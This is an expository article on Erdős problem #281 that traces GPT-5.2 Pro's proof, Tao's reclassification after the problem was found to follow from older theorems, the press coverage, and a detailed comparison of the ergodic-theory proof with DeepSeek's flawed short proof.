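# GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem #281 compared with the proof from earlier literature

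## What does Erdős problem #281 ask?

Erdős problem #281, posed by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham in 1980, is a number theory question about covering the integers with regularly spaced sets. It drew attention in January 2026, when Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, and the mathematician Terence Tao listed the result as an AI solution to an open problem. Tao reclassified it after a forum user showed that the answer follows from two much older theorems.

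### Classes, choices and leftovers

The *congruence class* a (mod n) is the set of all integers that leave the same remainder as a when divided by n. The number n is called the *modulus*. For example, 1 (mod 3) consists of the integers …, −8, −5, −2, 1, 4, 7, 10, …, which all leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. Each modulus n has exactly n classes, and each class contains one of every n consecutive integers.

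For a list of moduli n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …, a *residue choice* consists of one class aᵢ (mod nᵢ) for each modulus. The *uncovered set* is the set of integers that lie in none of the chosen classes. With the moduli 2 and 3, choosing 0 (mod 2) and 0 (mod 3) removes the even numbers and the multiples of 3, which leaves 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and so on. Choosing 1 (mod 2) and 0 (mod 3) leaves 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16 and so on. Both choices leave two out of every six consecutive integers uncovered.

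Sometimes every integer belongs to at least one of the classes. *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* (Filaseta, Ford and colleagues, 2007) opens with the example of 0 (mod 2), 0 (mod 3), 1 (mod 4), 1 (mod 6) and 11 (mod 12). The pattern repeats every 12 integers, so it is enough to check 0 to 11. The first class contains the even numbers, the second adds 3 and 9, the third adds 1 and 5, the fourth adds 7, and the fifth adds 11. A finite list of classes that together contain every integer is called a covering system.

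Erdős came to covering systems through a 1934 letter from Romanoff, who asked whether every large odd number is the sum of a prime and a power of 2. The answer is no, and Erdős found an infinite arithmetic progression of odd numbers none of which has that form. In *On Some Problems in Number Theory*, he later called the covering congruences that came out of this work "perhaps the most interesting new problem I raised (so far)". The outstanding question for him was whether the smallest modulus of a covering system can be arbitrarily large. Problem #281 is a related but less famous question about infinite lists of moduli.

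### How much is left: density

Number theorists measure the size of an uncovered set by its *density*. If the fraction of the integers from 1 to N that belong to the set approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the density. For example, the multiples of 3 have density 1/3.

The ratio does not always approach a single value as N grows. For example, the positive integers whose first decimal digit is 1 make up 1/9 of the integers up to 999 but about 5/9 of those up to 1999, and the same swing repeats at every power of ten. The *upper density* of a set is the highest value that the ratio keeps returning to or near (here 5/9), and the *lower density* is the lowest (here 1/9).

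This complication never arises for finitely many moduli, because the uncovered set repeats with a period equal to the least common multiple of the moduli, so its density exists and is a fraction. But Besicovitch showed in 1934 that the integers divisible by none of the moduli in an infinite list can fail to have a density. Erdős Problems, the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects such questions, records this result under problem #486. Density 0 is still well defined, because if the upper density is 0, the lower density must be 0 too.

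### The exact statement

Let n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … be an infinite sequence of moduli. Suppose that for every choice of one residue class aᵢ mod nᵢ for each i, the set of integers in none of the chosen classes has density 0. Erdős problem #281 asks whether for every ε > 0 there is a k, independent of the choice of classes, such that the set of integers in none of the first k classes has density less than ε.

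The hypothesis is about what the whole infinite sequence does to the integers, one residue choice at a time. The question is about a finite stage, and about all residue choices together. The number k may depend on ε and on the moduli, but it may not depend on the residues. In the order of the quantifiers, the conclusion has "for every ε there is a k such that for every residue choice", and the phrase about residue choices comes last. Put it before "there is a k" and the claim becomes weaker, because each residue choice could then have a k of its own. There are infinitely many residue choices, so nobody can simply take the largest of those k's: there may be no largest. (In a race with infinitely many runners, every one of them may finish without there being any hour by which they have all finished.)

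The conclusion easily implies the hypothesis. If the first k classes always leave a set of density less than ε uncovered, then the whole sequence leaves a set of upper density less than ε, because adding classes can only shrink the uncovered set. Since such a k exists for every ε > 0, the upper density is 0.

The forward direction is harder, only partly because k must be uniform. Even for a single residue choice, an infinite list of classes can cover every integer while every finite part of it leaves a large share uncovered. The moduli 4, 8, 16, 32, … give an example. If the integers are listed as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …, the first class can be the one modulo 4 that contains 0, the second the one modulo 8 that contains 1, the third the one modulo 16 that contains −1, and so on. Every integer is then in some class, so the uncovered set is empty. But the densities of the classes add up to 1/4 +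 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so any finite number of them leaves at least half of the integers uncovered.

This isn't a counterexample to #281, because the sequence 4, 8, 16, … fails the hypothesis. If every residue is chosen to be 0, the numbers left are those that aren't multiples of 4, and they have density 3/4. The example does rule out any argument that uses only a single residue choice to infer that, if nothing is left at the end, little can be left after some finite number of moduli. A proof has to use the fact that the hypothesis covers every residue choice. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof and the proof from the earlier literature both do this, in different ways.

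The question can also be stated more compactly. For a fixed k, there are only n₁ · n₂ · … · nₖ ways to choose the first k classes, so the density of uncovered integers has a largest possible value, Dₖ. This value never increases as k grows, and the question is whether the hypothesis implies that Dₖ tends to 0.

### When the moduli share no factors

For some sequences the answer takes a few lines. Suppose the moduli are pairwise coprime, meaning that no two of them have a common factor above 1. The Chinese remainder theorem then says that every combination of remainders occurs exactly once in each run of n₁ · n₂ · … · nₖ consecutive integers. Take 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 210. An integer escapes the chosen classes if it has the one remaining remainder modulo 2, either of two remainders modulo 3, any of four modulo 5 and any of six modulo 7. That makes 1 · 2 · 4 · 6 = 48 survivors in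 every 210 integers, or

1/2 · 2/3 · 4/5 · 6/7 = 8/35 ≈ 0.229.

Changing the residues changes which 48 integers survive, but not how many. So for ε = 1/4, k = 4 works for every choice of residues. It is the smallest k that does, since 2, 3 and 5 alone leave 4/15 of the integers, or about 0.267.

For any pairwise coprime moduli, the uncovered density after k steps is the product of the factors 1 − 1/nᵢ, about which, as Filaseta and colleagues write, "there is no mystery". If the sequence runs through all the primes, the product tends to 0 because the sum of the reciprocals of the primes is infinite. It falls slowly, taking about 55 primes to get below 1/10. For the squares of the primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on), the sum of the reciprocals is finite, and choosing residue 0 for every modulus leaves uncovered the integers that no prime square divides, whose density is 6/π², or about 0.61. That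 sequence fails the hypothesis, so #281 does not apply to it. When a coprime sequence satisfies the hypothesis, the product tends to 0, and a k that works for one residue choice works for all.

### What shared factors do

The moduli 2 and 4 are the smallest example where the product formula fails. The formula gives 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 as the proportion of integers that avoid both chosen classes. If the classes are 0 (mod 2) and 0 (mod 4), the actual proportion is 1/2, because the first class contains the second. If they are 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 4), it is 1/4.

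With more moduli the spread widens. The moduli 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 leave nothing uncovered with the residues of the covering system above. With all residues equal to 0, they leave the integers divisible by neither 2 nor 3, which are a third of all integers. The product is 55/288, about 0.19. This is the average uncovered proportion over all choices of residues, because if each residue is picked at random, any given integer escapes all the classes with a probability equal to the product. For the moduli 2 and 4, half of the residue choices leave 1/2 uncovered and the other half leave 1/4, so the average is 3/8, which equals the product.

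But #281 concerns the residue choice that covers least, and an average doesn't show how much that choice leaves uncovered. Suppose the moduli are all the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, …. The product tends to 0, so a typical residue choice eventually leaves very little uncovered. But choosing residue 0 for every modulus covers no odd numbers, so Dₖ is at least 1/2 for every k.

Most research on covering systems studies the opposite case, where the residues cover as much as they can. Filaseta and colleagues show that any finite set of moduli has some residue choice that leaves an uncovered density no greater than the product. They also show that the uncovered density is always at least the product minus the sum of 1/(nᵢnⱼ) over the pairs of moduli that share a factor. For 2 and 4 this gives 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, exactly what the better of the two choices leaves. Starting from this inequality, they proved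 another conjecture of Erdős and Graham, that if the moduli are distinct, lie between N and KN, and N is large enough, then a positive share of the integers (depending only on K) stays uncovered whatever the residues. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018) also studied the density of the uncovered set in *On the Erdős Covering Problem*. Lower bounds of this sort limit how much the residues can cover, but Problem #281 needs an upper bound on the density left uncovered by the residues that cover least.

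### The 1980 book and the word "open"

The problem comes from *Old and New Problems and Results in Combinatorial Number Theory*, a 128-page monograph by Erdős and Graham with a chapter on covering congruences. The book lists a great many problems and has roughly 700 citations. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) point out that finding which of those citations bear on a particular problem is extremely slow. Mathematicians are still answering Erdős and Graham's questions. Adenwalla (2026), for example, settled a different one about covering systems built from the divisors of a single number.

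The number 281 comes from Bloom's list of Erdős problems, not from Erdős himself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom began the list for personal use in early 2023 because it was hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. The site opened with a couple of hundred problems. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives the count for 17 October 2026 as 1,221, of which 576 are resolved. Bloom has sometimes restated a problem more clearly where Erdős's wording was hard to follow, and asks readers to report any restatement that changes the content.

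Each problem on the site has a status, but "open" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Every open problem has a disclaimer that the status reflects the site owner's current belief, and that there may be literature the owner doesn't know of. Bloom tells visitors, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved". Bubeck and colleagues take "open" to mean, roughly and at a minimum, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. That doesn't imply that a specialist ever tried to solve the problem.

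The "open" label has often been wrong. In 2025 Bubeck and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not yet mark as solved. The solution to one of them, #1043, was in a side comment between two theorems of a 1961 paper, and the paper's reviewer had missed it. A few months later Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems labelled "open". It gave meaningful and correct answers to 13, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. The researchers concluded that those 13 had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them, #397, had been a question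 in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Dillies described the DeepMind paper in an online forum discussion as a long way of saying that "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published" (Stephan, Dillies and colleagues, 2026).

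## What happened in January 2026, and what exactly did Tao say?

On 14 January 2026, the page for problem #281 on Bloom's site still had no solution. It listed only a few easy observations. One was that the hypothesis forces the sum of 1/nᵢ to be infinite.

According to Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro on 17 January. The conversation he shared has one prompt and one reply. The model reasoned for 41 minutes and returned a complete proof, with no hints or corrections along the way. Early announcements included the words "no prior solutions found".

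### Tao's first verdict

Tao began his response in the site's discussion thread for the problem with "Very nice!". He wrote that the method impressed him less than "the avoidance of errors", in particular errors in the order of limits or quantifiers, which he called "the main pitfall to avoid here". He added that earlier language models "would almost certainly have fumbled these delicate issues".

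A failed attempt at the same problem shows what he meant. As the news spread, a commenter in an online discussion gave the prompt to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, which quickly returned a short proof by contradiction. The proof correctly shows that if no k works for some ε, then a single choice of residues leaves at least a share ε of the integers uncovered at every finite stage. The next step is wrong. It claims that the integers left uncovered by all the moduli must also have density at least ε, which would contradict the hypothesis, but the moduli 4, 8, 16, … with suitable residues are a counterexample. The commenter also asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to compare this proof with GPT-5.2 Pro's and got the answer that the two were equivalent, but human readers pointed out the gap.

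So a language model's approval is weak evidence that a proof of #281 is right. According to Okonkwo, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also approved the GPT-5.2 Pro proof, but Tao's check is much stronger evidence. The proof uses ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that evolve by a fixed rule. Tao translated it into combinatorial language, replaced its main theorem with a different tool, worked through the derivation again, and found that it held.

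Okonkwo also describes a false alarm. Another researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly on the argument to look for weaknesses. The model flagged one gap, in the second step, and suggested a way around it using Fatou's lemma, which states that for non-negative functions, the integral of the lower limit is at most the lower limit of the integrals. Tao objected that the suggestion used the inequality backwards, a mistake he knew well because he had just taught graduate measure theory. But the suggestion applied the lemma to the complement of the set in question, which reverses the inequality, so the step was fine.

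In the thread, Tao also said he was placing the result in Section 1 of his wiki, the public page where he records AI contributions to Erdős problems. Section 1 lists results on open problems, and he called this one "perhaps the most unambiguous instance of such, to date". In context, "such" means a Section 1 result, so Tao was praising how clearly the result fit that category, not the proof's depth or difficulty.

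### The older route

A forum user called KoishiChan then pointed to older relevant results, and Tao followed up the references. He found that the answer follows from a 1936 paper by Harold Davenport and Erdős himself, together with Rogers' theorem, which says that choosing residue 0 for every modulus leaves the most integers uncovered. Tao marked the date and the authors with an exclamation mark in brackets. He wrote that he was moving the problem to Section 2, which is for AI results where someone later found an earlier human solution, and added in brackets, "though the new proof is still rather different from the literature proof".

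Erdős co-wrote the 1936 paper, so it is puzzling that he and Graham posed a question in 1980 that the paper nearly answers. Tao emailed the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum, who agreed that the two theorems settle the problem immediately. Tenenbaum guessed that the formulation of the problem "has been altered in some way", but Okonkwo reports that no other version is known.

Tao's simpler explanation was that Rogers' theorem had not had "the dissemination it deserves", and that Erdős may just not have remembered it when he and Graham drew up their long list of questions. Tao himself had not known of the theorem until KoishiChan's comment. Filaseta and his four co-authors had not known of it either when they wrote their 2007 paper on covering systems, and they added a mention only after Tenenbaum alerted them. Tao's explanation seems likelier because it only requires Erdős to have missed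 what five experts in the same area also missed, whereas Tenenbaum's requires an original wording that nobody has produced.

On 19 January, two days after Somani's query, Tao recounted the episode in a blog post about Rogers' theorem. He already knew that the older route existed, but still wrote that Somani had "solved" the problem "through an AI query", by "an elegant ergodic theory argument". He added that KoishiChan had found, shortly afterwards, that Rogers' theorem reduces the problem to the 1936 result. The reclassification therefore withdrew only the claim that the problem had been open, in the sense of having no answer in the literature. Tao did not take back his judgement that the proof is correct, or his praise for how it handles limits.

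### What "rather different" compares

Tao mentioned the difference between the proofs in an aside, in a sentence about moving a wiki entry. In the main part of the sentence he gave up the claim of priority, and in the aside he added that, although the answer was within reach of older theorems, the argument Somani posted is not the one that uses them. He did not say there how the proofs differ or how much he meant by "rather". According to Okonkwo, Tao also called them "different proofs" while allowing for some conceptual overlap, so he evidently did not mean that they have nothing in common.

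Some readers took Tao's aside as a finding about the model's training. When someone in an online discussion suggested that the older proof might have been in the training data, another commenter replied that Tao's point was that the new proof was not just read out of the training set, but Tao hadn't said that. A proof that differs from a known argument is good evidence that the model did not copy that argument. As a third commenter objected at the time, though, the model could still have learned from a text that neither Tao nor KoishiChan had come across, perhaps one about a different problem solved by a similar method. The objection is fair. Tao's comparison could not have ruled out such a text, although this doesn't show that one exists.

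The phrase "literature proof" can also be misleading, because the proof combines two theorems that were published separately, thirty years apart. As far as anyone has reported, KoishiChan was the first to combine them to answer this question, and did so after GPT-5.2 Pro had produced its proof. The two theorems could have influenced the model, but no earlier written proof of #281 is known.

Tao came closest to discussing training data in a parenthetical remark in the blog post. He had been unable to find Rogers' theorem anywhere online, and he suggested that this could explain why mathematicians rarely cite it and why it was "not known to AI tools". This is a guess about one theorem. If Tao is right, it helps explain why GPT-5.2 Pro didn't give the short proof that uses Rogers' theorem, but it doesn't explain where the model's longer proof came from.

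### How the coverage handled it

"No prior solutions found" was defensible on the first day if readers took it literally, as the result of a search. "Open" on Bloom's site had only ever meant that no solution had been found. The claim was out of date two days later, but the announcements kept circulating.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* presents the result as an AI solution to an open problem and quotes "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" as Tao's current view. It adds that earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, but that Tao confirms the proof is "rather different". That phrase is an aside in the sentence where Tao moved the problem out of Section 1. The article leaves out this reclassification, so a reader would not learn that he had withdrawn his first verdict.

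The Decoder also puts Tao's words after "may have influenced" and introduces them with "confirms", so they read as a reply to a suspicion about influence. In the thread he was only comparing two arguments, which can be rather different even when the person who wrote one has read the other. The plural "earlier proofs" is also wrong, since the earlier literature contained theorems that could be combined into a proof of #281 but, as far as anyone knows, no actual proof of it.

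The Decoder goes on to report a warning from Tao about skewed perceptions of AI, which comes from a different source, a Mastodon post of 17 January. In it, Tao (2026) described a strong reporting bias, in which people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to say so, and the reports they do make rarely go viral. He recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record failures as well as successes. Based on it, he put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", which still makes for an impressive number of AI contributions because more than 600 problems are outstanding. Most of these contributions were on problems near the easy end, and he saw no sign yet that the median Erdős problem was within reach. He did not mention #281 in the post. The bias he described affects how often one should expect such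 successes, but not whether this proof is correct or original.

Okonkwo recounts the story of the older theorems in the right order, including the emails with Tenenbaum, but her quotations are less reliable. She changes Tao's "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" to "the clearest first-of-its-kind result", which drops the "perhaps" and adds a claim he did not make. That claim is also wrong, since The Decoder dates the first autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem that Tao confirmed to 4 January. Okonkwo also calls the problem a conjecture, though Erdős and Graham had asked a question. Her comment that AI "just finds what humans forgot to cite" doesn't fit this case, because a human found the forgotten theorem and the AI's proof doesn't use it.

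Several commenters wrote that Erdős had published the solution ninety years earlier, and that Somani and Tao had not bothered to look it up. One asked why anyone would list a problem as unsolved after solving it. Davenport and Erdős's 1936 paper doesn't contain the solution. It proves a theorem about sets of multiples, which for #281 covers only the case where every residue is 0. The problem concerns every choice of residues at once, and Rogers' theorem reduces them all to that case. That theorem first appeared in print in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who credited it to a private communication from Rogers. Tao concluded in the blog post that Erdős was apparently unaware of it when he posed the problem.

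## How does the GPT-5.2 Pro proof work?

The GPT-5.2 Pro proof first shows, for each residue choice separately, that the density left uncovered by the first k classes shrinks to 0 as k grows. A standard compactness argument then gives one k that works for every residue choice. The compactness argument is the easy part, and DeepSeek's failed proof contains a correct version of it. DeepSeek's error is in the first step, which can easily seem to need no proof.

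### The short proof that fails

DeepSeek's proof, posted by the Hacker News user sequin, first supposes that the answer to #281 is no. Then there is some ε > 0 such that, for every k, some residue choice leaves a density of at least ε uncovered by its first k classes. We call such a choice bad at stage k. A choice that is bad at one stage is also bad at every earlier stage, because adding classes never increases the uncovered density.

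There are only n₁ possible first classes, so at least one begins choices that are bad at arbitrarily late stages. With that class fixed, at least one of the n₂ possible second classes continues it to choices that are bad at arbitrarily late stages. Fixing that class too and continuing in the same way gives a single infinite residue choice that is bad at every stage. DeepSeek stated the same argument in topological terms, using a shrinking sequence of closed sets in a compact space.

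The proof is correct up to this point, but DeepSeek then mistakenly takes the density of the final uncovered set to be the limit of the densities at the finite stages.

The moduli 4, 8, 16, … with suitable residues refute this, but the moduli 4, 16, 64, … give a counterexample that is easier to follow. If the class for the modulus 4ⁱ is i (mod 4ⁱ), the classes are 1 (mod 4), 2 (mod 16), 3 (mod 64) and so on. Any finite number of these classes remove less than 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the integers, so more than 2/3 remain at every finite stage. But each positive integer i lies in the i-th class, so all the classes together remove every positive integer.

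| Last class added | Density left uncovered | Smallest positive integer left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mod 4) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 (mod 16) | 11/16 ≈ 0.688 | 3 |
| 3 (mod 64) | 43/64 ≈ 0.672 | 4 |
| 4 (mod 256) | 171/256 ≈ 0.668 | 6 |
| 5 (mod 1024) | 171/256 ≈ 0.668 | 6 |

(The class 5 (mod 1024) adds nothing, because 1 (mod 4) already contains it. Zero and many negative integers also escape all the classes, but density counts only the positive integers.)

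DeepSeek calculated the density of the final uncovered set as if the order of two limits made no difference, and took them in the wrong order. The density depends on letting k go to infinity before N. With N fixed, the uncovered share of the integers from 1 to N reaches 0 by the time k equals N. DeepSeek's order keeps k fixed while N grows, so the share approaches a value above 2/3 instead.

A reader of the Hacker News thread found the gap with a similar example. For each n, remove the integers whose remainder modulo 6ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ. This removes a share of 1/3ⁿ, and since 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, more than half of the integers remain after any finite number of these removals. But every positive integer is eventually removed, because it is smaller than 2ⁿ for large enough n. Another reader agreed and estimated that the remaining density is about 0.56. The example removes many residue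 classes for each modulus, whereas #281 allows only one, but it still refutes the general claim that DeepSeek relied on.

A third reader, who knew no ergodic theory, said DeepSeek's proof was easier to follow than GPT-5.2 Pro's, but that is because DeepSeek's proof leaves out the hard part.

DeepSeek applied the hypothesis only to the bad residue choice. A bad choice can leave density 0 in the end, as i (mod 4ⁱ) does, so the contradiction has to come from another residue choice with the same moduli. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof finds one by shifting the classes.

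### From density to measure

The proof replaces the integers with a larger collection of numbers, the *profinite integers*. A profinite integer is a list of remainders, one for every modulus, that are consistent with each other. For example, if the remainder modulo 12 is 7, then the remainder modulo 4 must be 3 and the remainder modulo 3 must be 1. Every ordinary integer gives such a list, but there are many more lists than integers. One of them has remainders 1, 5, 21, 85, … modulo 4, 16, 64, 256, …, where each number is four times the one before, plus 1. These remainders are consistent, since 21 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 16, and so on. No ordinary integer has them, because the remainders of a positive integer m settle at m once the modulus is larger than m, and those of −m settle at m below the modulus. (Okonkwo calls the profinite integers "infinite adelic integers", which is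 not the usual name.)

Profinite integers can be added by adding their remainders, so a set of them can be shifted by any profinite integer, including one that isn't an ordinary integer.

We can pick a profinite integer uniformly at random, though we cannot pick an ordinary integer so that all are equally likely. We first pick its remainder modulo 2, with both values equally likely. Three remainders modulo 6 agree with that one, so we pick one of the three at random. We then pick one of the four remainders modulo 24 that agree with the result, one of five modulo 120, and so on through the factorials. The probability that the resulting number lies in a given set is the *Haar measure* of the set, written μ. A residue class modulo m has measure 1/m, and shifting a set never changes its measure.

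For finitely many classes, the uncovered set's measure and density are equal. The set repeats with period L, the least common multiple of the moduli, so if r of the L possible remainders avoid the classes, both equal r/L.

For more complicated sets, the density and the measure can differ. The numbers n! + n (2, 4, 9, 28, 125, …) have density 0, but some of them lie in each residue class of every modulus m. This is because n! is a multiple of m once n is at least m, and n! + n then has the same remainder as n. The set therefore comes arbitrarily close to every profinite integer, so its closure (the set together with everything it comes arbitrarily close to) has measure 1. Demangos and Longhi (2024), in *Densities on Dedekind domains, completions and Haar measure*, study when the density of a set equals the Haar measure of its closure, for a much wider class of number systems than the integers.

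The proof moves to the profinite integers because measure has a property that density lacks. If each set in an infinite sequence contains the next, their measures converge to the measure of their intersection. *Ergodic Theory*, a set of lecture notes (Green, 2015), includes this property in the definition of a probability measure. For density, the integers above 10, above 100, above 1,000 and so on are a counterexample. Each of these sets has density 1, but no integer belongs to all of them, so their intersection has density 0.

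Now fix a residue choice, and let C be the set of profinite integers that lie in none of its classes, for the whole infinite list. Let dₖ be the density of the integers that avoid the first k classes. Since dₖ is also a measure, the property in Green's definition gives

μ(C) = lim dₖ as k → ∞.

This looks like DeepSeek's false claim, but it is true because it concerns the measure of C rather than the density of the integers in C. For the classes i (mod 4ⁱ), μ(C) is about 0.668, although C contains no positive integer. This is possible because the set of ordinary integers has measure 0. Each integer has measure at most 1/m for every m, and therefore measure 0, and there are only countably many integers.

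The hypothesis of #281 is about ordinary integers, so the proof still has to show that if C has positive measure, some choice of residues leaves many ordinary integers uncovered.

### Averaging over shifts

Suppose μ(C) = c > 0. For a profinite integer x, let A(x, N) be the share of the N numbers x + 1, …, x + N that lie in C.

If x is chosen at random according to Haar measure, then x + 1, x + 2, x + 3 and so on have the same distribution, because shifts don't change Haar measure. Each of them lies in C with probability c, so the average of A(x, N) over all x is exactly c for every N.

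If A(x, N) tended to 0 for every x, this average would also have to tend to 0 as N grew, since A(x, N) is never more than 1. But the average stays at c, so for at least one x the share does not tend to 0. The precise tool is the *reverse Fatou inequality*, which gives

∫ lim sup A(x, N) dμ(x) ≥ lim sup ∫ A(x, N) dμ(x) = c.

The integral is the average over all x, and the lim sup is the upper limit that defines upper density. If the lim sup averages at least c over all x, then it is at least c for some x. For that x, the set of positive integers n with x + n in C has upper density at least c.

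The proof needs the upper limit of 1 on A(x, N). Suppose a lottery draws a number between 0 and 1, and the N-th prize is N if the number is below 1/N and 0 otherwise. The average value of the N-th prize is always 1. But for any drawn number above 0, the prize is 0 once N is large enough. The average can stay at 1 while the prizes tend to 0 only because the prizes have no upper limit.

The mistaken concern about the direction of Fatou's lemma was about this step. Applying the lemma to 1 − A(x, N), the share of steps spent outside C, gives the lower bound on the time spent inside C that the proof needs, whereas applying it directly to A(x, N) gives only an upper bound on the average of the lower limits.

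### A shift is another residue choice

The number x + n lies in C exactly when, for every i, x + n does not have remainder aᵢ modulo nᵢ. If xᵢ is the remainder of x modulo nᵢ, this means that n is not in the class aᵢ − xᵢ (mod nᵢ) for any i. These classes are another choice of residues for the same moduli, so the integers they leave uncovered are exactly the n for which x + n lies in C.

The averaging argument gives an x for which these integers have upper density at least c > 0. But under the hypothesis of #281, every residue choice leaves a set of density 0, and the shifted classes are also a residue choice. This is a contradiction, so μ(C) = 0. Since μ(C) is the limit of dₖ, the density left after k classes tends to 0 for the original residue choice.

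If x were an ordinary integer, the shift would move the uncovered set a fixed distance along the number line without changing its density. The proof needs shifts by profinite integers that aren't ordinary integers, because these can change the residues in ways that no shift by an ordinary integer can.

### The averaging argument on the powers of 4

For the classes i (mod 4ⁱ), the averaging argument predicts that some shift leaves an upper density of at least 0.668, even though the original classes leave no positive integer at all. The proof doesn't say which shift, but one is easy to find here. Take the profinite integer x from before, whose remainders modulo 4, 16, 64 and 256 are 1, 5, 21 and 85. (Only its remainders modulo powers of 4 matter.) Subtracting them from 1, 2, 3 and 4 turns the classes into

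0 (mod 4), 13 (mod 16), 46 (mod 64), 175 (mod 256), …

The original classes cover every positive integer because the i-th class starts at i, much earlier than would be expected if its members were spread at random. In the shifted list, the smallest positive member of the i-th class is about two-thirds of 4ⁱ. The four classes shown cover 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 of the integers from 1 to 256. The next two classes start at 688 and 2,737, and all later ones also start above 256, so the other 171 integers are left uncovered. As the range grows, the uncovered share approaches 0.668.

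The moduli 4, 16, 64, … therefore don't satisfy the hypothesis of #281, and choosing residues such as i (mod 4ⁱ) can't avoid the contradiction in the proof.

As with 4, 8, 16, …, the all-zero choice shows the same thing more simply, since it leaves a density of 3/4 uncovered. But no shift of i (mod 4ⁱ) produces the all-zero choice, because the classes 1 (mod 4) and 2 (mod 16) are disjoint and stay disjoint after any shift, whereas 0 (mod 4) contains 0 (mod 16). The averaging argument therefore yields a different choice, which leaves less uncovered but still far more than the hypothesis allows.

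### One k for every residue choice

At this point the proof has shown that for every residue choice and every ε > 0 there is a k after which less than ε remains. That k may depend on the residue choice, and #281 requires one that doesn't. To get one, the proof uses Dini's theorem, which states that if a decreasing sequence of continuous functions on a compact space converges at every point to a continuous function, then it converges uniformly, meaning at a rate that doesn't depend on the point.

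Here the points of the space are the infinite residue choices. Two choices count as close if they agree on a long initial run of classes. The space is compact because there are only finitely many options for each modulus. The functions are the densities dₖ, each of which assigns to a residue choice the density left by its first k classes. They satisfy the conditions of the theorem:

- Each dₖ is continuous, because it depends only on the first k classes, so choices that agree that far have the same value.
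- The values never increase as k grows.
- For every residue choice they tend to 0, as the averaging argument has just shown.

So for every ε there is a k for which dₖ is below ε at every residue choice, and this proves #281.

Compactness helps for the same reason as in the correct half of DeepSeek's proof. If no single k worked, there would be residue choices that took longer and longer to fall below ε. By fixing one class at a time, one could then build a residue choice that never fell below ε, which the averaging argument has ruled out. This step needs compactness because an infinite collection can, in general, have members that take longer and longer without having one that takes forever.

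Claude Opus was therefore wrong, though understandably, to judge the two proofs equivalent. They share the compactness argument, and DeepSeek's could be repaired by replacing its last step with the argument about shifts. But that argument is most of the work of proving the result, and it is the only place where either proof could use the hypothesis for more than one choice of residues.

Neither the averaging nor Dini's theorem gives an estimate of k. For a particular sequence of moduli that satisfies the hypothesis, one could find a suitable k by checking all n₁ · n₂ · … · nₖ choices of the first k classes for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the uncovered integers have density less than ε for every choice. The proof guarantees that such a k exists, so the search would end.

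### Birkhoff's theorem, Fatou's lemma or a maximal inequality

Any of three tools can carry out the averaging step. According to Okonkwo, GPT-5.2 Pro's proof used Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem. Tao's comments agree with this, since he said he replaced that theorem when he rewrote the argument. Somani's summary of the proof mentions Fatou's lemma, which makes the step shorter and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

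The lecture notes *The ergodic theorem* state Birkhoff's result for a rule T that moves the points of a probability space without changing the measure of any set. If T is also *ergodic*, meaning that every set it leaves unchanged has measure 0 or 1, then for almost every starting point x (all but a set of measure 0), the long-run average of a quantity along x, Tx, T²x, … equals its average over the whole space.

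In the proof, T is the map that adds 1. It preserves Haar measure, and it is ergodic because any set E that it leaves unchanged has measure 0 or 1. Adding 1 carries each class modulo m to the next, so E takes up the same share of every class. The remainders of a random number therefore give no information about whether it lies in E. But the remainders together determine the number, so membership of E is independent of itself, which gives μ(E) = μ(E)².

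Birkhoff's theorem then shows that A(x, N) converges to c for almost every x, so almost every shifted residue choice leaves an uncovered set with density exactly c. Using the theorem here is correct but unnecessary, because the proof needs only one shift for which the upper density is positive, and the reverse Fatou inequality is enough to give that.

Some such tool is needed because C can have exceptional starting points. Green shows that for a rotation of a circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn, the long-run averages of a continuous function converge for every starting point. The same is true here of the integers that avoid the first k classes, since they form a repeating pattern that the walk from every starting point meets with the same density. C lies inside all of these repeating sets, so the walk from any starting point meets C with upper density at most c. There is no matching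 lower bound for every x. In the 4ⁱ example, a walk that starts at 0 never meets C. No repeating pattern fits inside C, because every residue class contains positive integers and C contains none.

A *maximal inequality* limits how common such exceptions are. For a quantity f that is never negative, the maximal ergodic theorem in *The ergodic theorem* implies that

μ(x : some average of f along the path from x exceeds λ) ≤ (average of f over the whole space) / λ.

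The proof applies the inequality after removing the first K classes, for some large K. The remaining numbers form a repeating pattern of density d, slightly more than c. Let f be 1 on the part of this pattern that the later classes remove and 0 elsewhere, so that its average over the whole space is only d − c. By the inequality, for most starting points the later classes never remove more than a small share λ of the numbers seen so far. The uncovered set seen from such a starting point therefore has lower density at least d − λ.

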